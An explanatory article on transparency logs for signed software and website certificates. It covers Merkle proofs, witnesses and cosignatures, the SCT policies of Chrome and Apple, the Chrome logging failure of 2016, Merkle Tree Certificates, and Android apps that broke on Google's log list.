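# Devices that reject signatures lacking proof of public logging

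## Signatures, public logs and proofs of logging

A digital signature lets a device check who approved a file. The signing authority, the person or body whose approval the device accepts, computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the device checks it with the matching public key. Phones do this before they install an update, and browsers do it before they open a secure connection to a website. A valid signature shows that somebody used the authority's key, but not that anyone other than the recipient has seen the signed file. Some devices and programs therefore reject even a validly signed file unless they also get proof that it has an entry in a public log, an append-only list that anyone can read.

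### What a valid signature leaves open

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (a company whose signatures assure browsers that a website is the real one). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report on the break-in, counts at least 531 rogue certificates, the earliest from 10 July. One covered all of Google's subdomains, and for weeks attackers used it to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew of, but the Google certificate came to light only on 28 August, when someone posted its contents online. Investigators could not determine from the company's own records what else the intruder had signed, because the records were on the compromised servers and showed signs of tampering.

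A signing key can be misused without being stolen. In February 2016 the FBI publicly demanded that Apple write a special version of its phone software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a Princeton CITP blog post written during the dispute, treats the publicity as the exception and considers what would happen if a government made the same demand in secret. iPhones accept only updates that Apple has signed, so a government can order Apple to sign a backdoored version and keep quiet about it. The authority that holds a key may also misuse it, through bad faith or carelessness.

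The signature scheme works as designed in each of these cases. The trouble is that the attacker can make a single forged item, show it to a single victim, and never let it come before anyone able to recognise the forgery. The remedy is a stricter rule of acceptance:

> Accept an item only if the signing authority's signature on it is valid AND a proof shows that a public log contains it.

A device that accepts an item when the proof of logging is missing gains very little from checking for it, since an attacker can leave the proof out. Engineers call this failing open. A device that refuses the item whenever it cannot carry out the check fails closed.

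### One hash for a whole log

A log may hold many millions of entries, too many for a small device to download or store. The device instead needs a short proof about one entry. Merkle trees, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, make such proofs possible.

The building block is a cryptographic hash function, written H below. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice), and nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same output. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define the tree with two formulas. The sign || means that one string follows directly on another:

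- the hash of a leaf, for an entry d, is H(0x00 || d);
- the hash of a node, for the two hashes beneath it, is H(0x01 || left || right).

Take a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. Each entry gets a leaf hash, h0 to h7. Neighbouring hashes join in pairs until a single one remains, the root:

```
                     root
              /               \
          n0123               n4567
         /     \             /     \
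      n01       n23       n45       n67
      / \       / \       / \       / \
    h0   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Changing any entry changes its leaf hash and every node above it, including the root. The one-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, an attacker could present the two hashes beneath a node as a log entry and "prove" that the log contains an entry nobody submitted.

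Suppose a device receives entry 5 and already holds a root hash that it has reason to accept. An inclusion proof consists of the three hashes that the device cannot compute for itself: h4, n67 and n0123. The device then works its way up the tree:

1. h5 = H(0x00 || entry 5)
2. n45 = H(0x01 || h4 || h5)
3. n4567 = H(0x01 || n45 || n67)
4. root = H(0x01 || n0123 || n4567)

If the result equals the root the device holds, entry 5 is in the log at that position. To pass off a different entry, someone would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The device never sees the other seven entries. It works out which side each supplied hash goes on from the entry's number in binary, so it needs no separate instructions. For entry 5, the number is 101. The device reads the digits from right to left, placing the supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0.

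The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log2(n) hashes for a log of n entries. That is three hashes for eight entries, 20 for a million and 27 for a hundred million. If n is not a power of two, the tree splits at the largest power of two below n, and some entries are closer to the root and need fewer hashes. In a log of seven entries, for example, the last one needs only two.

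### Checkpoints and consistency proofs

All this assumes that the device has the right root. It gets the root from a checkpoint, which is the log's signed statement of its size and root hash at one moment. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, calls this a "signed tree head". *tlog checkpoint*, a specification that several log projects share, requires the log operator to sign only three lines of text: a name that identifies the log, the number of entries, and the root hash. A checkpoint stays this short however many entries the log holds, and it commits the operator to every one of them.

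A log's root changes whenever an entry is added, so an operator could remove or rewrite an old entry and present the new root as the result of normal growth. A consistency proof rules this out. Suppose a device holds a checkpoint for the example log at six entries and receives one for eight. The proof consists of n0123, n45 and n67. The device recomputes the old root from the first two, as H(0x01 || n0123 || n45), and the new root from all three, as H(0x01 || n0123 || H(0x01 || n45 || n67)). Each result must match the root in its checkpoint. Since both calculations use n0123 and n45, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. If someone had altered entry 2, no value of n0123 could produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes.

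*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a routine for client programs based on this. The client stores the latest checkpoint it has seen and accepts a newer one only with a valid consistency proof. An operator who shows such a client a false entry must keep serving it a false history indefinitely, because every later checkpoint has to contain that entry. A single mistake, such as sending that client an honest checkpoint, exposes the deception. Detection is therefore likely in the long run for a client that stays in contact with the outside world, but the routine gives much less protection to a client that an attacker can isolate.

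### Monitors

Parties called monitors read every entry to find ones that should not exist, because neither kind of proof checks what the entries contain. They cannot rely on the operator's search page instead, since it could omit the entry they are looking for. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matches.

Who can judge an entry depends on the log. Only a website's owner can say whether they requested a given certificate. The log for the Go programming language records a hash for each version of each software package, and anyone can check it for versions with two different hashes. pkg.go.dev's *sumdbverify* (2025) copies the whole log and runs this check. If a log records firmware together with its source code and build tools, anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare the result with the logged version. A log's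 designer therefore has to decide early what an entry will contain. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls this the most important part of deploying a log: an entry must contain enough information for monitors to pick out what concerns them, without exposing private data.

Even a capable monitor can miss certificates that are in public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. The certificates were in public logs the whole time. Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to certificates they did not request, yet it learned of the problem only in September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance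 of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons: the monitor raised no alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its output was too noisy to review by hand, and because of the noise the company had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had abused the certificates.

The same episode shows what happens without the acceptance rule. Most programs that connect to a service like 1.1.1.1 do not require logging, so they would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. Cloudflare called the detection lucky.

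### Split views

An attacker who controls both the authority's key and the log's signing key can get around all the protections described so far. He takes the eight-entry log, replaces entry 5 with a forgery, computes the new root and signs a second checkpoint for eight entries. The victim's device receives the forgery, the second checkpoint and an inclusion proof, and every check passes. The proof uses the same three hashes as before, since none of them depends on entry 5. The monitors read the original log and find nothing wrong. This is called a split view, because different parties see different contents for the same log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

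One response is to let devices compare checkpoints with one another afterwards, a practice known as gossip. Princeton CITP gives two reasons why this fails for software updates. By the time the device would compare checkpoints, it may already be running the backdoored software, which can switch the comparison off. An attacker who holds the device or controls its internet connection can also prevent the comparison. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI had the phone and could have kept it offline permanently. Valsorda concludes in *Modern Transparency Logs* that gossip and stored checkpoints both fail where an attacker has compromised the system itself. The evidence against a split view therefore has to reach the device with the item, before the device accepts it.

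### Witnesses and cosignatures

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoints after checking that the log has only grown. Its signature on a checkpoint is called a cosignature. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the stated size with its own record, and verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, the two root hashes must be identical. If these checks pass, the witness saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped cosignature. The witness must check and save in one indivisible step, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could leave it with the older of two checkpoints on record.

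In the attack on entry 5, an honest witness that has already signed the true checkpoint for eight entries will refuse to sign the false one, because the two have the same size but different roots. The witness does not need to read any entries and stores only one checkpoint per log. This takes so few resources that organisations run witnesses as a free public service.

In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message to the mailing list of Sigsum (a project that maintains a public log of signatures), Möller pointed out that a client usually sees one cosigned checkpoint and none of the history before it. He reads the cosignature as describing the state of the witness: it has seen this tree, and so has what it needs to detect a later contradiction. A reply added that a cosignature excludes only those split views that someone has presented to that witness. A device should therefore require cosignatures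 from several independent witnesses, a number known as its quorum.

The monitors' choice of witnesses also matters. If devices rely on one set of witnesses and monitors on an entirely different set, the operator can show each set a different tree and, according to another message on the Sigsum list, nobody will notice. Devices and monitors therefore need at least one honest witness in common. In Valsorda's example, devices require three cosignatures out of ten, so monitors must see eight, because any three and any eight out of ten share at least one member. In general, if devices require q cosignatures out of n, monitors need n − q + 1, assuming the shared witness is honest. To allow for f dishonest witnesses, the overlap must grow to f + 1, so monitors need n − q + f + 1. With ten witnesses, a device quorum of six and two dishonest witnesses, monitors need seven cosignatures. A lower device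 quorum is convenient for the log operator but requires monitors to see more cosignatures.

Even with shared witnesses, a log operator can cheat by delaying what a monitor sees. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a log that keeps giving a monitor an old checkpoint while the witnesses sign new ones. The attacker's entry appears in a later checkpoint and a device accepts it, but the monitor learns of it much later or never. No party has signed anything false, so there is no misbehaviour to prove afterwards. Timestamps on the cosignatures address this. A witness re-signs a checkpoint only while it is the latest one it has seen, so a monitor that requires recent cosignatures can tell that its copy is up to date. Monitors need a larger set of cosignatures, and the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still marks how they should obtain it as under discussion.

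### Who checks what, and what works offline

| Check | Who performs it | Possible without a network? |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's signature on the item is valid | Device | Yes |
| The item is in the tree that the checkpoint describes | Device | Yes, if an inclusion proof comes with the item |
| The log and a quorum of witnesses signed the checkpoint | Device | Yes, with the keys stored in advance |
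| The checkpoint extends the last one the device saw | Device | Yes, if a consistency proof comes with the item |
| The log has only grown | Witnesses | No |
| Every entry is legitimate | Monitors | No |
| The monitors' copy of the log is up to date | Monitors | No |

The device needs only to do computations on data that it already holds or receives with the item. It already holds its trust policy, which consists of the keys of the log and the witnesses, and the quorum rule. With the item it receives a proof bundle, a file containing the signature and everything needed to check the logging. Valsorda describes the logging part of such a file, which contains the entry's number, the hashes of the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures. He likens these together to a signature and the trust policy to a public key. The comparison is apt because a program can check them against the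 policy offline, so someone could bring the bundle to the device on a memory stick.

The signatures in a bundle must remain secure for as long as the device is in service. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for their format, now recommends the ML-DSA-44 signature scheme for new deployments because it is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

An offline device can use an inclusion proof to check that an entry is in the log, but not whether a newer entry has since replaced it.

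### What the rule forces an attacker to do

*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) describes what can happen when a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate. If the certificate is in no log and no log operator colludes, browsers reject it because it lacks a proof of logging. If it is in a log, browsers accept it, but the website's owner can see it and have it revoked. If a log operator colludes and supplies a false proof, browsers may accept the certificate until someone compares the proof with the public log and the operator is no longer trusted.

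Witnesses largely prevent that last possibility. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) write in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker who wants to deceive a device that demands W cosignatures must either control the authority's key and the keys of W witnesses, or submit the forgery to at least one honest witness and so expose it to public scrutiny. They add that this makes a stolen key less valuable to anyone who needs to work in secret.

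The Apple dispute illustrates how public logging could expose a backdoored update. If a government forced Apple to sign a backdoored version 11.2.1, the witnesses in Princeton CITP's proposal could not recognise the backdoor, but they would see two different files with the same version number. Giving the backdoored version its own number would do little to hide it, since a signed release that hardly any customer has received is itself suspicious. But a backdoor hidden in the ordinary release that everybody installs would pass every check, and logging would only ensure that researchers had a copy of the file.

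An inclusion proof is just as valid for a harmful item as for a good one. Transparency.dev writes, "Lies can also be recorded in logs," and compares an unwatched log to a shop's security cameras with nobody at the screens. Requiring proof of logging is therefore strongest against attackers who need lasting secrecy, as in a surveillance campaign. It is weaker against an attacker who needs a forgery to work for only an hour and does not mind if monitors find it the next day.

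### Where the idea came from

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to prove efficiently that one log is the beginning of a longer one. On 22 November 2011, less than three months after the rogue Google certificate in the DigiNotar affair became public, Laurie and Langley, both at Google, proposed that browsers should eventually require every public certificate to arrive with a proof of logging. This would be an actual inclusion proof, which a website owner could obtain only after the log had next signed its tree.

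ImperialViolet (2012) explains that the design moved to signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) to avoid delaying the issuing of certificates. With an SCT, the log operator only promises to publish the certificate soon. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2012), the first formal draft, still allowed clients to distrust certificates that lack a log's signature, and the later specification by Laurie and colleagues states the intent that clients would eventually "refuse to honor certificates that do not appear in a log".

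A different group, Syta and colleagues, introduced offline checking as a defense against a hostile network. They wanted thousands of witnesses, too many for a device to check one by one, so they combined the cosignatures into a single signature of around 100 bytes. Their prototype gathered cosignatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds, and adding it to an existing certificate log required changing 315 lines of code. The witness protocol described above instead attaches a separate cosignature for each witness.

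The two lines of work have since begun to merge. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would have each certificate authority keep a log of everything it issues. A certificate would consist of an inclusion proof, the authority's signature on its log and cosignatures from outside parties, so it could not exist without being logged.

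## Chrome and Apple devices: rejecting website certificates that lack log timestamps

Chrome refuses to open a secure connection to a public website unless the site's certificate comes with signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from at least two logs. iPhones, iPads and Macs apply almost the same rule. An SCT is only a log operator's promise to publish the certificate soon, so both rules are weaker than the one set out above, which requires proof that the log already contains the item. Someone other than the device has to check whether the log operators kept their promise.

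### How a certificate gets its timestamps

Website owners rarely deal with logs themselves. The certificate authority submits the certificate and usually embeds the SCTs in it, as DigiCert (2018), itself a certificate authority, explained when Apple announced its rule for certificates issued from 15 October 2018. Embedding poses a small puzzle: a log operator can sign an SCT only for a certificate it has received, yet the SCT has to go inside that same certificate. Certificate authorities get round this with a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The process runs as follows:

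1. The certificate authority confirms that the applicant controls the website, then signs a precertificate.
2. It sends the precertificate to two or more logs.
3. Each log returns an SCT, which contains the log's identifier, the time, and a signature covering the time and the certificate's contents.
4. The certificate authority puts the SCTs into a field of the final certificate and signs the whole.
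5. When a browser connects, the website sends this certificate. The browser takes the SCT field out again to reconstruct what each log operator signed, and checks the signatures with the log keys it has stored.

A website can also send SCTs separately during the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a secure connection. According to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, most web servers cannot do this, so certificate authorities should be prepared to embed SCTs in certificates.

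### The merge delay, and who checks the promise

A log operator that has issued an SCT must add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Apple keeps its own list of accepted logs and allows up to 24 hours for logs of the original design, but only one minute for newer "tile-based" logs, which publish their contents as static files.

If the operator breaks the promise, the SCT still passes every check the browser makes, because it contains no root hash or path through the tree that the browser could compare with the log. An attacker who has a certificate authority's key and the keys of two logs can produce a certificate that browsers accept but no public log contains. Even when everyone is honest, a certificate with SCTs from older logs may be in use for a day before a monitor can find it.

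Tile-based logs narrow this gap a little, because their SCTs include the entry's number, which makes the promise to log the certificate more specific and easier to check later. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, ignores an SCT from such a log if the number is missing. The code accepts any number, however, since it could verify the number only by consulting the log. Luke Valenta, an engineer, asked on Google's policy mailing list whether an entry number already implied a merge delay of zero. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, replied that an operator could assign a number first and publish the entry afterwards.

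Someone who holds an SCT can check whether the log kept its promise to include the certificate by waiting until the merge delay has passed and then looking for the entry. If the entry is missing, the SCT is signed evidence that the operator broke that promise. A monitor that only reads logs cannot discover the breach, because the certificate was never in the log. Neither company's acceptance rule requires the browser to check for the entry before it connects.

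Apple instead supervises log operators by monitoring each log, both for a period before accepting it and afterwards. It requires the log to be available 99% of the time, to include every certificate within the merge delay and to show everyone the same tree, and it can retire a log that fails. This monitoring should catch an operator whose servers lose entries, but it is much less likely to catch one who signs a single false SCT for one victim, because Apple would first have to come across that SCT.

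### What each company requires

Both policies depend on the state of each log at the moment the device checks the certificate. Google and Apple use the same names for the states:

| State of the log | Meaning | Do its SCTs count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied | No |
| Qualified | The company has accepted the log and is sending its key to devices | Yes |
| Usable | Certificate authorities can rely on the log | Yes |
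| Read-only | The log takes no new certificates but remains trusted | Yes |
| Retired | The company has withdrawn trust from a stated moment | Only if embedded and issued before that moment |
| Rejected | The company does not accept the log | No |

Below, a "current" log means one that is qualified, usable or read-only. Google's present policy and the one that Wilson (2021), in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, set out for Apple compare as follows:

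| | Chrome | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded SCTs, certificate lifetime up to 180 days | 2, from different logs | 2, from different logs |
| Embedded SCTs, longer lifetime | 3, from different logs | 3, from different logs (up to 398 days) |
| Log operators | At least 2 | At most 1 SCT per operator counts up to 180 days, at most 2 above |
| State of the logs | At least 1 must be current; the others may be retired | At least 1 must be current; the others may be retired |
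| SCTs sent separately | 2 from current logs with different operators | 2 from current logs, at least 1 of them sent separately |

For embedded SCTs, the two operator rules have the same effect. A certificate needs SCTs from at least two operators, whether it must have two SCTs with a cap of one per operator or three with a cap of two. Wilson wrote that Apple would not enforce its cap technically at first, to keep certificates compatible across the industry.

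Requiring at least one SCT from a currently approved log limits what someone can do with a stolen log key. In May 2020 Apple retired DigiCert's Log Server 2 because its signing key might have been compromised, and continued to count SCTs issued before the retirement. Anyone who had stolen the key could have backdated SCTs to before the retirement, but would still have needed an SCT from a log that Apple currently approved.

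Suppose a certificate authority issues a certificate for example.org on 10 September 2026, valid for 90 days, with two embedded SCTs from that day. One comes from a log called Alder, run by operator P, and the other from a log called Birch, run by operator Q. On 1 November Google and Apple both retire Birch. A user visits the site on 20 November.

Chrome checks the certificate like this:

1. The lifetime is under 180 days, so the certificate needs SCTs from two logs.
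2. Alder is usable, which satisfies the demand for one current log.
3. Birch is retired, but its SCT is older than the retirement, so it counts as the other log. Chrome also requires the earliest SCT on the certificate to predate the retirement, and it does.
4. P and Q are different operators. Chrome accepts the certificate.

An iPhone also requires two SCTs and counts at most one from each operator. Alder is currently approved, Birch was approved when it issued its SCT, and each operator contributes one SCT, so the iPhone also accepts the certificate.

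Small changes to the example alter the result:

| Change | Chrome | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| P runs both logs | Rejects: only one operator | Rejects: only one SCT counts |
| Both companies have retired Alder as well | Rejects: no current log | Rejects: no current log |
| The server sends the SCTs separately | Rejects: Birch no longer counts | Rejects: Birch no longer counts |
| The lifetime is 190 days | Rejects: a third SCT is missing | Rejects: a third SCT is missing |
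| The lifetime is 190 days, with a third SCT from another current log run by P | Accepts | Accepts: two SCTs from P count |
| The expiry time is exactly 180 days after the start time | Accepts | Rejects: a third SCT is missing |

The last row comes from a difference of one second. Chromium's code subtracts the start time from the expiry time and gets 180 days. Apple's written definition includes both the first and the last second, so the lifetime is 180 days and one second, which Apple rounds up to 181 days. A certificate authority can avoid the problem by ending the certificate a second earlier. Sectigo's *Apple proposes 47-day SSL/TLS certificate lifespans by 2029* describes an industry decision of April 2025 to reduce the maximum lifetime in steps to 47 days. The distinction will soon stop mattering because no certificates will last long enough to need the higher number of timestamps.

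Chrome refuses a certificate that lacks enough SCTs, but Google does not treat issuing one as a violation by the certificate authority. The rule covers only authorities that Chrome trusts by default, so a company can run a private authority for its internal websites without publishing those sites' names. Administrators can also switch enforcement off in certain cases.

### Why enforcement stops on an outdated device

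All these checks depend on a list of logs that changes. Google publishes a new list every day and sends it to Chrome with software updates and separately. Chrome enforces the rule only while its newest list is less than 70 days old.

Apple's documentation did not mention a comparable limit until a developer asked about it. In March 2026, Bailey Basile of Apple confirmed in a reply to *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026) that a device stops enforcement once it has been unable to verify for 60 days that it has the latest log list.

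In both cases the device fails open, meaning that it keeps accepting certificates but stops requiring SCTs. With an outdated list, the device may accept SCTs that it should refuse, because the list does not show which logs the company has since retired. It may also reject good certificates, because the list lacks new logs. These rejections would become more common every month as certificate authorities moved to newer logs, until the device could open hardly any websites.

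Google also says the timeout helps the rest of the web, because it lets a new log come into full use on a predictable date. Apple waits at least 74 days after accepting a log before it tells certificate authorities that they can rely on it. By then, any Apple device whose list still lacks the log has passed the 60-day limit and stopped enforcing the rule. That wait is also longer than Chrome's 70-day limit. Without a timeout, certificate authorities would have to avoid new logs for as long as any old device remained in use. Google urges other developers who enforce the rule to adopt a similar limit, since an app that copies the list of logs and never updates it will eventually reject valid certificates.

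The drawback is that an attacker no longer needs SCTs if they can keep a device from updating for ten weeks, or if the target has just started using an old laptop that has gone that long without an update. The attacker still needs a certificate signed by a trusted authority, as was the case before browsers required logging. Chromium's code compares the date of the list with the device's own clock, so setting the clock 70 days ahead also turns off enforcement.

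I don't think this is a design flaw in a web browser, because millions of websites depend on logs they did not choose, and wrongly rejecting their certificates would harm their visitors. Apple decided differently for its AI servers. It controls both the iPhones and the servers, and iPhones send data only to servers whose software is in a public log.

### The failure of November 2016

Chrome once failed closed by accident. In 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, investigated how it had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. According to the trade magazine CIO, the investigation missed more than 150 other certificates that Symantec had issued without the domain owners' approval. Google responded with a special rule for Symantec. From version 53, released in September 2016, Chrome would accept Symantec certificates issued after 1 June 2016 only if they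 met Chrome's logging policy.

Chrome also stopped trusting all logs once its log data was ten weeks old, counted at that time from the day Google built the software. No certificate could then meet the logging policy. From mid-November, copies of Chrome 53 that had passed the limit rejected even properly logged Symantec certificates under the new rule. Chrome 54 had the same fault.

The error message made things worse by giving a false explanation. A user's report on Launchpad, a website for reporting software faults, quotes it as stating that the server's certificate "was not publicly disclosed". On another Launchpad page, *chromium-browser*, a user of the Linux system Ubuntu traced the fault to the ten-week limit and asked, "Could we perhaps just get the same build packaged again?" That would have given the browser a new build date and fixed the fault for another ten weeks without any change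 to the code.

The fault also affected WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages. Chromium's *WebView FAQ for Symantec Certificate Transparency Issue* listed 27 December 2016 and 7 January 2017 as the dates when particular builds of version 54 would stop working. It warned that people setting up a new phone might be unable to get past a Wi-Fi network's login page. App developers could only ask users to update.

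People who updated regularly hardly noticed, because a new WebView came out about every six weeks. The problem mainly affected people who could not update easily. Google had no control over updates for devices outside its app store, such as Amazon's Fire tablets. Google also sent out an automatic fix, but Tencent Cloud told its customers that most users in China could not reach Chrome's servers and would have to upgrade to version 55 themselves.

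On 12 November Google's engineers changed the code so that an expired list would no longer block a connection. Chromium still treats every certificate as non-compliant once the list is 70 days old, because a log may have lost its approval in the meantime, but Chrome now ignores that result when deciding whether to connect. The two rules would have been harmless separately, but together they gave the browser a hidden expiry date that only people without a working update channel were likely to reach. The same danger exists for any device that is meant to fail closed and seldom goes online.

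### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Chrome began to accept SCTs from tile-based logs with version 134, in March 2025. DeBlasio, announcing the change for Google, said each certificate still needed at least one SCT from a log of the original design. The new software had never handled the load of a log in everyday use, and if several tile-based logs had failed at once, certificates relying on them alone would have stopped working.

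The condition also protected monitors. Tile-based logs have a different interface for reading entries, and a monitor that did not support it would have missed any certificate that appeared only in those logs, even though browsers would still have accepted the certificate as properly logged. DeBlasio therefore warned monitor operators that they might miss certificates if an older log failed.

By November 2025, Chrome had accepted tile-based logs from three operators, running two different programs, and many of the large monitors could read them. In *Discussion*, a message to the same mailing list, DeBlasio (2025) therefore proposed dropping the condition. He calculated that even if Google changed Chrome that month, certificates could not safely do without an older log until mid-March 2026. Certificate authorities had to wait for older copies of Chrome to update or reach the timeout, because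 until then those copies would still apply the condition. Google's current policy no longer contains the condition, although Chromium keeps the code for it behind a switch.

A smaller change removed one way of delivering SCTs. Along with its certificate, a website can send a recent statement from the certificate authority that the certificate is still valid. These statements, called OCSP responses, could contain SCTs. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, announced that Chrome would stop counting SCTs delivered this way from version 148, due on 5 May 2026. Significantly fewer than one in ten million connections had been using them. SCTs now have to arrive in the certificate itself or in the handshake.

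### Merkle Tree Certificates

Signatures that can resist quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a certificate with SCTs carries several. A current signature can be as small as 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420. Two SCTs and the authority's signature would therefore add up to 7,260 bytes, sent with every new connection. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that Chrome has no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with such signatures from public authorities. Google is instead backing Merkle Tree Certificates, the IETF draft mentioned earlier, in which an inclusion proof replaces the promise.

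Today an authority signs a precertificate and then asks for SCTs. The draft reverses this order. The authority first adds the certificate's details to its own log, then signs part of the tree and collects cosignatures on it from outside parties. One round of signing covers every certificate added since the last round. The draft estimates that if an authority did this every two seconds, each round would cover about 2,500 certificates, and an inclusion proof would need 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

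Each entry can yield two kinds of certificate. A *standalone certificate* contains the inclusion proof and all the signatures. A *landmark-relative certificate* contains an inclusion proof but no signatures, and works if the browser already holds the hash that the proof leads to. The browser maker supplies these hashes in the background, after checking that enough cosigners have seen the same tree. With a new landmark every hour, an inclusion proof would take about 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

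The browser needs little storage for this. If certificates last seven days and the authority sets a landmark every hour, at most 169 landmarks can cover unexpired certificates. Each landmark needs up to two hashes, so the browser stores at most 338 hashes (10,816 bytes) per authority.

When a browser connects to a website, it can indicate which landmarks it has. A laptop that has been off for three weeks has none that cover a current certificate, so the website sends the standalone version. With three ML-DSA-44 signatures and a proof of 12 hashes, the logging data takes up 7,644 bytes instead of 736. The laptop can still check everything with its stored keys. Outdated landmarks therefore use some extra bandwidth, whereas today's browsers skip the logging check altogether when their log list is outdated.

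Other stored data can still go out of date. If a browser maker has dropped a cosigner or blocked a range of entries in an authority's log, the laptop will not have received that update. The draft lets browser makers decide which cosigners to require, and does not specify how long a browser should rely on an old set of keys.

Google writes that an authority using the new system cannot issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The draft warns, however, that a dishonest authority could keep a consistent log but refuse to show some of its entries. Witnesses would still cosign the log, since they check only that it has grown correctly, and monitors would know the missing entries only by number. The draft says browsers can require cosignatures from mirrors, which keep and serve a full copy of the log, or block the missing entries by number without knowing what they contain.

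Adoption of the new certificates is moving quickly. Google first tested them with Cloudflare, using an ordinary certificate as a backup for each new one. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) invited applications from July for test cosigners. In September, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that Apple had committed to the new certificates, with rules on three cosignatures and a seven-day lifetime. According to *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026), Cloudflare plans to issue them from early 2027 through its own certificate authority, which has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities browsers and devices trust. Under its February plan, Google would at first admit only organisations that already run established certificate logs, then open to other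 authorities in the third quarter of 2027.

The schedule has since become more urgent. On 3 December 2026, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google promised Merkle Tree Certificates "very early next year" and announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from authorities whose keys use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Using the public logs, Hurst (2026) found in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that this affects about 23% of all unexpired certificates. He links the deadline to the US government's warning, the day before Google's announcement, about new findings that affect cryptography now in use. Nobody has said publicly which algorithm the findings concern. Google's announcement does not mention the keys used by logs. The original log standard allows operators to sign SCTs with either P-256 or RSA keys, so a practical attack on P-256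 would let an attacker forge SCTs as well as certificates.

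## Apps that kept an outdated list of logs

Many Android apps also began requiring SCTs, but their developers relied on the list of logs Google maintained for Chrome. In June 2025, a small change to that list made apps crash for tens of millions of people. Google has since cut such apps off from the live list, so older ones must stop connecting or rely on a check that anyone can pass.

### A borrowed list

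Android had no built-in check for SCTs until version 16. Developers who wanted one usually used appmattus/certificatetransparency, a free code library. *Official Android library for CT* (Dizon, 2024) called it the de facto choice and noted that it depended on one developer. He maintains it in his spare time, according to *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025), a talk about the crashes. Apps that include the library download Chrome's list of logs every time they start.

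Google publishes the list so that certificate authorities can choose logs that Chrome will accept and monitors can find out which logs to read. Its terms do not allow other programs to enforce logging with the list unless Google has agreed. When a developer asked in 2023 which Android library Google preferred, Google answered in *CT on Android and update on v2 log list* that it knew of none that followed all the practices needed for safe enforcement. One library's author replied that he now released a new version every week with an updated copy of the list. However, a weekly release helps only if app developers adopt it and users then install the updated app.

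On 21 June 2025 Google added a log operator called Geomys to the list. The list has separate fields for logs of the original design and for tile-based logs, and Geomys's entry left the first field empty. The library checked the format so strictly that it crashed on the empty field, which made the apps crash as soon as people opened them. DeBlasio names McDonald's, Lowe's, UPS, Deutsche Telekom and several banks among the companies affected. About five and a half hours after the first message in Jeffrey (2025), *Recent change in log list v3 broke log list parsing*, Google's Roger Ng reported a stopgap, a new version of the list with a fake log in the empty field. No log had failed, and the apps' certificates were valid. The library had also crashed in 2022, when Google changed the list's format.

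### Why Google could not simply change its list

Google has to change the list regularly. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period. After that period, Google removes the log and its operator may shut it down. New logs replace old ones about every six months. Google must also be able to retire a log at short notice. Because so many apps depend on the list, any of these changes could cause an outage in software that Google did not write and could not update.

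The older list format, v2, shows how long this can delay a change. In January 2026 an employee of an unnamed maker of Android devices asked Google for help in 方一格 (2026), *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT*. The company had built the library into its devices' factory software in 2021, and ordinary app updates could not replace it. Many of the devices were still switched off in customers' warehouses. About 2,000 had already run into the problem, and the company feared millions more would fail to activate once its servers renewed their certificates in April.

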